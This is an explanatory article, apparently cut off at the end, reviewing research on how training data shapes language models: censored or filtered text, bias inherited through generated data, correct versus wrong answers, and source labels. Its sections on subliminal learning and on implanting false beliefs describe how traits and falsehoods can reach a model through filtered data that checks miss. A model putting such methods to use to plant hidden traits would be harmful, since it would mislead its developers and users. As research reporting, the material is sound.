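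Searching all the claimants' media together made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but on the English questions it also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the study used to measure accuracy. Adding state media lowered this agreement in eight of sixteen tests and raised it in two, while retrieving from Wikipedia raised it in seven of eight. This comparison favors Wikipedia, which supplied both the documents and the answer key. The comparison between languages is better evidence that a one-sided pool of sources adds slant.

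### What a model loses when text is missing

The audits show that text is disappearing, but they don't measure how its loss affects models. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured this by training small models from scratch on the same collection of educational web pages, with and without sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. Removing those sites cut the text by 8 percent but barely changed the average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which was 42.5 percent with them and 42.8 percent without them. After another 1,158 news publishers were removed, the average was 42.6 percent.

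Republication explains part of this. The researchers found passages from the *New York Times* in the filtered data, mostly because other sites had republished them. Removing all the listed news publishers did not reduce knowledge of recent and political facts. The researchers attributed this to republication as well as other sources.

Models trained without the blocked sites did do worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at rejecting claims altered to mislead them. In a separate test, adding medical sites back late in training raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 percent. These models had only 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and scored close to chance on some general tests, so larger models might show losses that these could not.

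In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed a subject from the training data rather than a set of publishers. To test whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, they used medicine as a harmless substitute. They marked the medical text in a large web collection with a classifier, then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, some without the documents classified as medical and some with only the medical words and phrases hidden.

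The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not drop noticeably, though hiding individual words slightly lowered their biology scores. When asked common health questions, the models trained with hidden words answered correctly at most about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model, as judged by a language model. They still gave answers, with one describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria and another listing cancer and heart disease as causes of dry lips. These replies fit the general tendency of models to guess when they lack information.

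Removing whole documents did less damage than hiding words. On medical text, the largest model trained without medical documents predicted about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. The model trained with hidden words did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth. The first model had evidently learned a good deal from medical phrases in documents about other subjects. In both experiments, the damage depended on how much related text remained. A model will still learn a widely reported election result if many newspapers are missing from its training data, but it may not learn a fact that only one local paper printed if that paper is missing.

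Rathi and Radford also found that hiding a subject during training made it easier to teach a model to decline questions about that subject. When they trained their models to decline health questions but answer others, the model with medical words hidden declined health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. But they knew exactly which subject they had removed, while a developer whose data lacks text from thousands of unrelated publishers has no list of what is missing.

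### A censored encyclopedia

Missing text can also change how a model treats the subjects that remain. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) gave an early demonstration using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Many language programs relied on these embeddings before large language models became standard. Yang and Roberts compared embeddings that other researchers had made, by the same method, from Chinese Wikipedia and from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia.

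China has blocked Chinese Wikipedia completely since 2015, which reduced its readership. Baidu Baike had about 16 times as many entries in 2019, but its staff review edits before publication. It had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square, and when Yang and Roberts tried to create a similar entry, the site returned an error.

The researchers measured whether political words lay closer to words for stability and prosperity or to words for chaos and decline. Words for freedom and democracy lay closer to chaos in the Baidu embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones, by 0.62 and 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one. Words for the Communist Party lay closer to stability in the Baidu embeddings, by 1.05. The difference for freedom disappeared when the researchers used a general list of positive and negative words instead.

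As expected, the Baidu embeddings linked dissidents more closely with chaos. Surprisingly, they also gave them more favourable scores on the general word list. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike mentions these people too rarely for their names to form stable associations. Of 18 such figures, 12 had more links on Chinese Wikipedia, which is much smaller.

To see whether this mattered in use, the researchers trained programs to classify news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. The best type of program was right about 83 percent of the time with Baidu's embeddings and 82 percent with Wikipedia's, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen no problem. But the mistakes differed. Programs using Baidu's embeddings rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively than those using Wikipedia's,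 and headlines about people the party honours more positively. One Baidu-based program classified as negative a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy.

The study cannot separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two encyclopedias, such as who writes for them. But it shows that the choice of training text can change a model's judgments on particular subjects without affecting its average score.

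### Filtering that creates its own gaps

Developers can remove any propaganda from the remaining text, but this creates further omissions. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for a model of 34 European languages. Tilde first excluded blacklisted web addresses in all languages, including those of Russian state outlets that the European Union has banned. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

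They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics with a program that groups texts by shared words, and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 percent of the documents. They argue that Russian law has already made the text one-sided. Public opposition to the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, so Russian text on the war is much more likely to repeat the government's view than text in the other languages.

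That is a good reason to distrust the text, but a topic filter does not separate one view from another. It would delete an exiled journalist's report on the war along with a ministry's statement, and it might also delete an account of a medieval battle. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from discussion forums. They did not evaluate political bias or train a second model without the filter, so it is unknown whether the filter made the answers less slanted. The model can still produce Russian text about the war, and what it learned on the subject must come mostly from other languages and from whatever the filter missed.

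For languages with little text, the company repeated the available documents up to 2.5 times during training. In a small test, the model made fewer than one language error per 100 words of Latvian, compared with about three for the European model EuroLLM and almost ten for Google's Gemma 2. On tests of factual knowledge, it did about as well as other European models on translated American questions and better on national school exams. It did worse than Gemma 2 on both. Repetition may help a model write a language well, but it adds no facts or viewpoints. If a developer repeated all the Belarusian text in FineWeb-2, state media would still supply 7.8 percent of the pages.

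## Bias passed from one model to another through generated text

A developer who runs short of text can have a language model write more instead of reusing existing text. This synthetic data now plays a large part in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a shortage of high-quality data as the main reason, and mentions a model for particular cultures whose fine-tuning data was more than half synthetic. Another reason is cost. In distillation, developers train a smaller or cheaper student model to imitate the output of another model, the teacher.

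A student model learns to match the frequencies in a teacher model's text just as it does with human text. A slant in the teacher's training data can therefore reach a student that never saw the original documents.

### Fine-tuning on generated biographies and survey answers

Li and colleagues tested this mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which they fine-tuned on text it had generated, so both models were versions of the same one. They mixed the generated text with real data, using 3,600 biographies of people in six professions to test for gender bias and 2,833 survey questions with answers to test for cultural bias. Generated text made up 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of each mix.

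They used six kinds of prompt to bring out different biases. For the biographies, the prompts described people like these:

| What the prompt reveals | One person | Two people, with a request to write about the "outstanding one" |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | A female professor | A man and a woman who are professors at the same university |
| Several traits | A 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture | A woman of 20 and a man of 40 from different cultures |
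| Only a name | João | Two colleagues known by their names |

A seventh, neutral prompt asked for a biography of someone such as a professor. The researchers call the share of generated text the "bias ratio", but it counts all the text written to these prompts, whether or not it is slanted. They also had no comparison set of generated text known to be unbiased. The results therefore show the effect of adding this text, which may come partly from differences between human and machine writing other than bias.

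The researchers then tested the model on ten tasks. Three were about gender: naming a person's profession from a biography, suggesting a salary, and choosing whom to hire from eight names. The other seven were about culture and included spotting insults, hate speech and spam in four languages, and writing stories about characters with Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish names.

The added text made the model better at naming men's professions and worse at naming women's, whatever the prompt and the share. Suggested salaries rose for both sexes, but rose more for men with every prompt except the one that compared two names. In the hiring task, the model chose Spanish names more often and Arabic names less often. The neutral prompt produced the largest disparities in this task, even though it didn't mention gender.

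A larger share of generated text did not always do more harm. On tasks that involve recognising prejudice, such as misogyny or homophobia, scores dropped even at small shares and kept falling as the share grew. But on less related tasks, such as detecting spam or vulgar language, scores generally improved when 10 or 20 percent of the data was generated. A developer who tested only spam and vulgar language detection would conclude that the generated text had helped. In the stories, negative adjectives became more common for Arabic characters at shares of 20 and 50 percent, and less common for Spanish characters at every share.

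The gap between men's and women's suggested salaries widened when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning over several rounds, each time with half the data generated from the neutral prompt. Accuracy at naming professions eventually fell for men as well as women.

The direction of the bias depends on the model. Four of Alibaba's Qwen models shifted against women, as Llama had, and the salary gap generally grew with model size. A DeepSeek model shifted the other way, and so did OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in a larger test with 89,600 biographies, suggesting lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini's earlier fairness training explains its shift, but they did not test this.

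### Three suspected causes and three remedies

The researchers offer three explanations. First, the model's answers to survey questions about values differed from people's answers, more so for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. Second, the generated biographies had an imbalance between groups. Third, the numbers the model computes to represent generated text differed from those it computes for real text.

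The researchers acknowledge that these are conjectures, and the second does not fit the results well. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architect, yet accuracy fell for women, which a developer would not have predicted from the number of women in the new data.

Each remedy targets one of the mismatches. The simplest puts a warning, "The following text may contain bias", in front of the generated text. A second hides words that identify a group, replacing "Arabic" with a blank, for example, or "she" with "they". The third adds a penalty to the training loss:

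penalty = (average representation of real text − average representation of generated text)²

The penalty is zero when the two averages coincide, so training pushes them together.

All three remedies reduced the loss of accuracy on women's biographies, and the warning reduced it most. The warning also helped with salaries, but it helped only modestly with hiring, and only when 5 percent of the data was generated. The penalty worked best on hiring and salaries, but when half the data was generated, the model still did slightly worse with some kinds of prompt than it did with no generated text. Hiding words was the weakest remedy for gender bias, since a biography can follow a stereotype without using any of the hidden words. None of the three worked reliably on the cultural tasks, and Li and colleagues conclude that developers also need to take care when generating the text.

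None of these remedies marks text as machine-written. The warning comes closest, because the researchers attached it to the generated text, so the model could tell that text from the rest. But the warning is about bias, and the researchers did not compare it with a label that only names the source, like those some developers add to pretraining documents. It is therefore unclear whether the warning helped because of its content or because it separated the generated text from the rest.

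### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A reader could look for stereotypes in the biographies, but in *subliminal learning* a student model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated one of that study's main experiments with models that anyone can download.

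The researchers gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls" and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything other than correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 replies. They then fine-tuned a student model on these lists, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction. They fine-tuned a control student on lists from a teacher with no special instruction. Finally, they asked both students to name their favourite animal.

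For several animals, the first student named the teacher's favourite far more often than the control did. The researchers also tested preferences for actors and politicians, and had teachers continue chess openings instead of lists of numbers. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But students trained on lists from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and a model from the French company Mistral showed almost no effect for any trait.

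*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same direction whatever it is writing, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. The student can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, which also makes it more likely to answer "cat" when asked about animals. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote, the effect almost disappeared. The mechanism also helps explain why some preferences don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the shift directly to a model did not change its favourite animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences either.

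### The dispute over fine-tuning methods

Most of these experiments fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which saves compute by keeping the model's existing parameters fixed and training a small set of new ones. A setting called the rank controls how many are added. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that LoRA itself causes the effect. Their Qwen students named cats in 39 percent of answers at rank 8, but in only about 1 percent at rank 256. The effect vanished when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters (full fine-tuning).

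The effect also depended on the wording around the question. Qwen's standard instructions begin with a line identifying the model as Qwen. When Nief and colleagues replaced this line with one identifying it as ChatGPT, the 39 percent fell to 1 percent. They could not tell whether their explanation covers the strong effects that Cloud and colleagues found in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

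Later experiments contradict the claim that the effect requires LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it with full fine-tuning in a small version of the open model Pythia. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that Nief and colleagues' comparison between ranks was flawed because it used the same learning rate for every rank, while low ranks need a higher one. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

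LoRA therefore makes the effect much easier to produce but isn't necessary for it. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting how freely a student can change favours simple solutions, and that learning a general liking for cats is a simpler way to fit the lists than memorising them. More lists have a similar effect because each one adds to what the student would have to memorise. Repeating the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times was no substitute for new ones.

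The original study's central claim, that a model can acquire a trait from filtered data that never mentions it, still holds. The claim that teacher and student must start from the same model seems too strict, although sharing one helps a great deal. In tests on Pythia models, Tang and colleagues counted how often a student's preference for an animal exceeded that of every control. This happened in 97 percent of runs when the teacher came from the same model, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points in the animal's probability. When the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, it happened in 19 percent of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

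These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, and their conditions can differ greatly from those of commercial training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a transmitted trait fades slowly over successive generations of students, whereas the bias that Li and colleagues studied grew from round to round.

### Copying a bias that the text describes

A model may also adopt a bias from text that openly discusses it. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They offered GPT-4o and a Qwen model coin-toss bets, such as winning $6 on tails and losing $5 on heads, and calculated each model's loss aversion from the bets it accepted. A score of 1 means gains and losses count equally, and a score of 2 means losses count double.

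With nothing to read, GPT-4o scored 1.09. It scored 1.79 after reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.52 after reading the full paper. After an abstract that reported almost no loss aversion, it scored 1.04. Qwen's scores moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 after the report of the weakest loss aversion to 1.17 after the report of the strongest. The papers treat loss aversion as a bias, yet the models' choices still resembled the behaviour described.

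The researchers weakened this result by telling the models to answer using only the information in the paper. A model that followed this instruction might report how the people in the paper would choose. In another experiment, the researchers described invented results without that instruction, and the models again followed the behaviour described, to about the same degree whether the sample was 43 people or 10,583. But that description did not call the behaviour a bias.

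In all of these tests, the researchers put the text in the prompt and did not train any models. The study therefore raises the possibility that models learn human biases when trained on accurate research about them, but it does not show that this happens. It also gives a reason to doubt that a warning like the one Li and colleagues used will stop a model from copying the text that follows it.

### What a check of the data can miss

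Fact-checking would find no error in an accurate paper on loss aversion, and a list of random numbers contains no claims that could be false or contradict each other. Searching the lists for owls would also find nothing. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

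The lists must still differ in some way, or the student could not learn from them. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number at the start of a list. These randomized lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A statistical test might therefore detect that a set of lists is unusual, if the developer has normal lists from the same model for comparison, but it would not reveal that the cause was a preference for bears.

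A hidden preference is easier to detect in other kinds of text. Feng and colleagues describe related experiments in which a teacher model with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes every answer that seems to hint at it. Later work found that people and language models could often still identify the preference from the remaining answers. Rewriting the data does not reliably prevent the transfer, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that student models often acquired the trait from paraphrased text as well. Changing the training method reduced the effect more.

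The same lists can have almost no effect under one training method and a strong effect under another, so a developer cannot judge their safety from the data alone. A record of which model wrote the lists, and under what instructions, would help, but the developer also has to test the student with more than one kind of question. Many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still brought up the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

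## Models trained on both right and wrong answers

If half of a model's training texts give correct solutions to a problem and half give wrong ones, frequency matching predicts that the model will split its probability evenly between them. Krestnikov tested this by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on mathematics problems. The models started from scratch, so they learned mathematics only from texts whose errors Krestnikov controlled. When the errors were random, the larger models gave somewhat more than half of the probability to correct solutions. This advantage almost always disappeared when the errors followed a consistent false rule.

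### Random errors and coherent errors

A program generated problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. In the main corpus (collection of training text), each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and subtracts 4x to get 2x + 15.

A random error replaces one step with a plausible but arbitrary result, and the next problem contains an unrelated mistake. Coherent errors apply one false rule to every problem of the same type. For example, the rule a(b + c) = ab + c leaves the last term unmultiplied, so 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 instead of 6x + 15. A model can learn this rule much as it learns the correct one, but no rule predicts the random errors.

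Krestnikov also built a standard corpus, in which each problem appears only once, solved correctly or incorrectly. The main models had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, and later tests used models with up to 3.08 billion.

The experiments were based on the idea of compression, which means describing data briefly. Training might favour correct solutions because a few rules account for all of them, while a model has to memorise random errors one by one. A coherent false rule is as brief as the true one, so training should not favour the true rule over it.

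### Measuring a preference for the truth

The usual test gives a model one problem with two solutions, one correct and one wrong, and checks which solution the model assigns the higher probability. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which that is the correct solution. This measure can show a preference when the model has none.

Suppose that half of the training solutions are correct and the wrong half takes five equally common forms. Each wrong form then makes up 10 percent of the data. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the correct solution 50 percent and each wrong one 10 percent, so the correct solution wins every comparison. To avoid this problem, Krestnikov compared the correct solution with all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have produced for the same problem:

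share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

In the example, the share is 50 ÷ (50 + 5 × 10), or 50 percent, no matter how many forms the wrong solutions take. A share clearly above 50 percent therefore indicates a real preference.

| Measure | A model that only copies frequencies, in the example | 86-million-parameter models, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | 100% | 87.4% |
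| Share against the one wrong solution in the corpus | 83% | 77.6% |
| Share against all possible wrong solutions | 50% | 59.0% |

The real problems do not all have five possible errors, so only the last row allows a direct comparison. It shows a preference of 9 percentage points. Using 50 percent as the baseline for the other two measures would overstate this preference three- to fourfold.

### What the models preferred

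The preference for correct solutions depended on the size of the model and on the corpus.

| Parameters | Main corpus, random errors | Standard corpus, random errors | Standard corpus, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

A model that can't do the mathematics spreads probability over many wrong answers, so the low shares in the first column are not evidence that small models are biased towards falsehood. When the training data contained no false rules, the share should have been 100 percent, but models with 3.5 million parameters reached only 64 percent, while those with 86 million reached 99.7 percent.

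When the errors in the main corpus were coherent, models gave the correct solutions between 43.5 and 48.8 percent of the probability. The share was below 50 percent because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and models usually give shorter text more probability. On the standard corpus, the larger models split their probability almost equally between correct and false solutions.

Frequency affected the two types of error differently. With coherent errors, the models usually followed whichever rule was more common in the data. Each problem has only one wrong solution in this case, so pair accuracy is a fair measure. For the smallest models, it was 47 percent when half of the data was correct, 28 percent when 40 percent was correct, and 10 percent when 20 percent was correct.

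Krestnikov trained models with 86 million parameters on one, two or four solutions with random errors for each correct one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50, 33 or 20 percent. The models gave it 56, 45 and 36 percent, which was more than its share of the training data each time, but a majority only when correct and wrong solutions were equally common.

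### Errors that a model can predict

A further experiment tested whether the preference depends on errors being unpredictable. The wrong answer to a multiplication was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts. In one version of the corpus, a single digit calculated from the problem determined which amount to add, so a model could learn to predict the wrong answer.

In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was about 55% when errors were unpredictable and about 43% when they were predictable. When the choice depended on two or three digits, the models learned the pattern less well and the share rose to about 50%.

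Even with a share of 43 percent, the models still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer the pattern predicted, by roughly two to one in most of these models. Much of the remaining probability went to wrong answers that the pattern did not predict. Krestnikov notes that the models may simply have become less confident about the correct answer, and that the two versions of the corpus used different problems. Still, the result shows that a preference for correct answers can disappear when the errors become learnable, even in the largest models tested.

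Adding evidence against a false rule did not restore the preference for correct answers either. In one early experiment, the false rule gave 10 × 5 as 40, and some of the texts then reported a count of 50 objects. When tested on ordinary problems, the smallest models favoured the correct answer in only about 49 percent of pairs. The false rule's answer was always too low by exactly the first number, so a model could learn the mismatch as a regular pattern. Linking problems so that one served as a check on another worked better, raising pair accuracy to between 60 and 71 percent. Krestnikov did not measure the share in that test, so it is uncertain how much of the gain was a real preference.

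### Withdrawn claims and limits

The paper's first version, from March 2026, relied on pair accuracy and claimed more. It reported that models with 3.5 million parameters favoured the correct solution in 47 percent of pairs when each type of problem had one false rule, 78 percent when the corpus switched at random between two such rules, and 88 percent with ten. This looked like strong support for the compression idea, because a larger set of rules takes longer to describe.

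But each extra rule also splits the wrong half of the data into smaller pieces, which raises pair accuracy even for a model that only copies frequencies. When Krestnikov measured the share instead, it was 48 percent with one or two rules and fell to 39 percent with ten. Krestnikov withdraws the claim in the current version, from November 2026. A second test of the compression idea, in which the set of false rules became steadily more complex, also failed to raise the share. The paper's title still calls truth a "compression artifact", but Krestnikov now presents compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a cause they established.

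That second test also produced an exception to the finding about coherent errors. In its simplest corpus, which had a single false rule, the correct solution's share was between 56 and 63 percent at all four model sizes. A consistent falsehood can therefore do worse than the truth, although the models showed no preference with any other coherent corpus.

The 59 percent result for random errors also does not hold in every test. In a larger series of tests on problems that were not in the training data, the share of correct answers was only 45.5 percent for models with 86 million parameters. A preference for correct answers appeared only in models of a newer design with more than 400 million parameters, where the share was 55 to 57 percent. Even these models are very small by current standards, and no one has repeated the experiment at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

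There is also no good evidence that models prefer right answers outside mathematics. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs with some names and places swapped for others. When the swaps were consistent, the models showed no preference for the original text. Random swaps gave no usable result because each name had so many possible replacements that even models trained on unaltered Wikipedia gave the correct name a share of less than 6 percent.

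### Formal writing as a cue

The mathematics problems gave the models few clues about which solutions to trust, but ordinary documents also differ in style. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues tested whether style affects which of two conflicting claims a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies for each, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. One set might read like newspaper articles and the other like novels. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on both, they checked which version of each fact the model gave the higher probability. Because the two versions were equally common, this comparison avoids the problem that distorted Krestnikov's early results.

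Models favored the newspaper version 64 percent of the time against novels and 61 percent against social media posts. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers, and models favored correctly spelled text over misspelled text 60 percent of the time. They still favored the newspaper version when the researchers phrased the test sentences like a novel. In the comparison with novels, the rate ranged from 55 percent for employers to 80 percent for birth dates. Within one family of models, the preference was stronger in larger models.

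Li and colleagues then tested where the preference came from by adding plainly written biographies that supported one version or the other. When novels and newspapers had equal support, the preference for newspapers disappeared. When nine biographies supported the novel for every one that supported the newspaper, the model favoured the novel. The same method created preferences between newspapers with invented names. Formal style seems to signal that a text will agree with other texts, and such agreement often accompanies accuracy but does not guarantee it. The same cue would make a model more likely to favour a false claim written in the style of a scientific report.

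Later work suggests that agreement between documents matters more than their apparent authority. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that all treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none made no difference to the model's answers. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the false belief on some tests, although this also made the documents more generic. Making the documents more consistent with one another and more direct about the claim had a much larger effect.

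These results do not contradict the 2024 study. Slocum and colleagues mostly changed the names in the documents, not their style, and all the documents agreed, so there were no contradictions among them for a cue to resolve. Plausible falsehoods usually persisted despite conflicting with what the model had learned earlier, even when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false or had a second model argue against the claim. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A coherent falsehood seems to be less stable when it conflicts with a large body of other text.

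### How a model could tell true from false

Other researchers have found that the activations of language models often separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show one way ordinary training could produce this separation. They trained very small transformers on pairs of statements, such as one giving the capital of France followed by one giving Winston Churchill's nationality. In each pair, either both answers were correct or both were random. A model that detects an error in the first statement can predict the second more accurately by putting less probability on the correct answer.

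The models learned this in two stages. They quickly memorised the usual answer for each subject, and much later began to separate examples that matched it from examples that did not. The method depends on errors occurring together. Ravfogel and colleagues found some evidence for this in news articles, where events labelled as certainly false appear together about twice as often as expected by chance. But the labels record whether an event took place, rather than whether the article is mistaken, so this evidence is indirect.

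In this experiment, the "true" answer is the one the model saw most often, and the false answers are random. If most of the training text had given the same wrong capital for France, the model would have memorised that city and treated Paris as the error. An internal signal of this type can help a developer detect unusual claims, but not mistakes that most of the sources share.

### Both answers can remain in the model

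Models trained on conflicting answers often retain both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham and colleagues found evidence of this by following predictions through GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, or stages of computation. They compared models trained on conflicting biographies with models trained on one biography per person. In both groups, predictions became steadily more certain until about layer 40. After that, predictions from the models trained on conflicting biographies became less certain as probability moved to the competing answer. The researchers found no general-purpose component for settling conflicts, and suggest that separate parts of the model may store the two answers.

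*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes training a small Qwen model on altered versions of facts and then asking it about each fact in several ways. For 37 percent of the facts it had known before this training, the model now gave both the correct and the altered answer, depending on the prompt. It gave only the altered answer for 29 percent, only the correct answer for 12 percent, and neither for the rest.

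A model can also retain traces of a claim it no longer repeats. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model 20 invented facts, one after another. Most conflicted with general knowledge. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 46 percent of questions about the earlier ones if the training had restated each fact in varied ways, but only 1 percent if it had repeated each fact in nearly the same words. Yet the model still gave many of the facts it could no longer use a much higher probability than before it learned them. A developer who trains a model on a correction should therefore test it with many different questions, because one right answer does not show that the old claim is gone.

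### When a larger amount of data helps

The answer a user sees also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each answer in proportion to its probability, and near 0 it always picks the most likely one. In the example with five wrong forms, the same model would be right half the time at temperature 1 and every time near 0. Pair accuracy is a poor measure of preference, but it gives some idea of how well a model will do at a low temperature.

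A model trained on both right and wrong answers can outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on the moves of human chess games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500 when the temperature was close to 0. Weak players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than any one player's move. The researchers also proved that a model that reproduces the average of its sources at temperature 1 cannot beat the best of them if all the sources cover the same situations equally. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that level, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data.

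A model trained on both right and wrong answers can be more accurate than any of its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20 percent of a set of invented facts. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the experts' writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The experts' errors were independent and no single wrong answer was as common as the right one, so the model could reach the higher accuracy without being trained to favor true answers.

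Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often have the same misconceptions. Their model could still do better than its sources if experts wrote mostly about subjects they knew, since correct answers would then be more common in the data. Collecting more text does not ensure this, because it depends on who writes about what.

Suppose that 20 percent of writers give the right date for an event and the rest are spread evenly over 40 wrong dates. In a sample of ten documents, a wrong date could easily be the most common by chance. In a thousand documents, the right date would appear about 200 times and each wrong one about 20 times, so a model that gives its most likely answer would almost certainly be right. But if 30 percent of writers believe the same wrong date, it would appear about 300 times in a thousand documents, and adding more documents from the same population would make the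 model more likely to give that date.

It is reasonable to hope that more training text will correct scattered errors, but not errors that many writers share. More text reduces the influence of chance, but it does not change which answer is most common among writers. Documents that copy a mistake from one another make the problem worse, because they add to the mistake's count without adding independent evidence.

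## Source labels added to training documents

Training on more text does not correct a mistake that most writers share, but a model trained on text labeled by source might learn to give unreliable sources less weight. Developers usually collect pages by web address but train on the text alone. Several research groups have put the address or another label at the start of each document.

Source labels have three possible benefits, which are easy to confuse. A model might learn faster with labels. Users might steer its output by putting a label before their question. Or the model might learn to give more weight to reliable sources when claims conflict. The evidence for the first two is much better than for the third, and neither implies the third.

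### What a label changes in the predictions

Suppose the 70 documents that date the bridge to 1931 all come from travel sites, and the 30 that give 1932 all come from the city engineer. Without labels, a model minimizes its loss on the date by giving 1931 a probability of 70 percent, which leaves a loss of 0.61. Labels let it predict 1931 after a travel site's address and 1932 after the engineer's, which reduces the loss to zero.

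The model can do this without favouring either source. When a user asks about the bridge and gives no label, the prediction is an average over the possible sources (the bar means "given"):

P(1931) = P(travel site) × P(1931 | travel site) + P(engineer) × P(1931 | engineer) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The labels separate the two accounts but do not resolve the dispute between them. To settle it in the engineer's favour, the model would have to give the engineer more weight than 30 percent of the documents, and frequency matching provides no reason to.

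### Faster training

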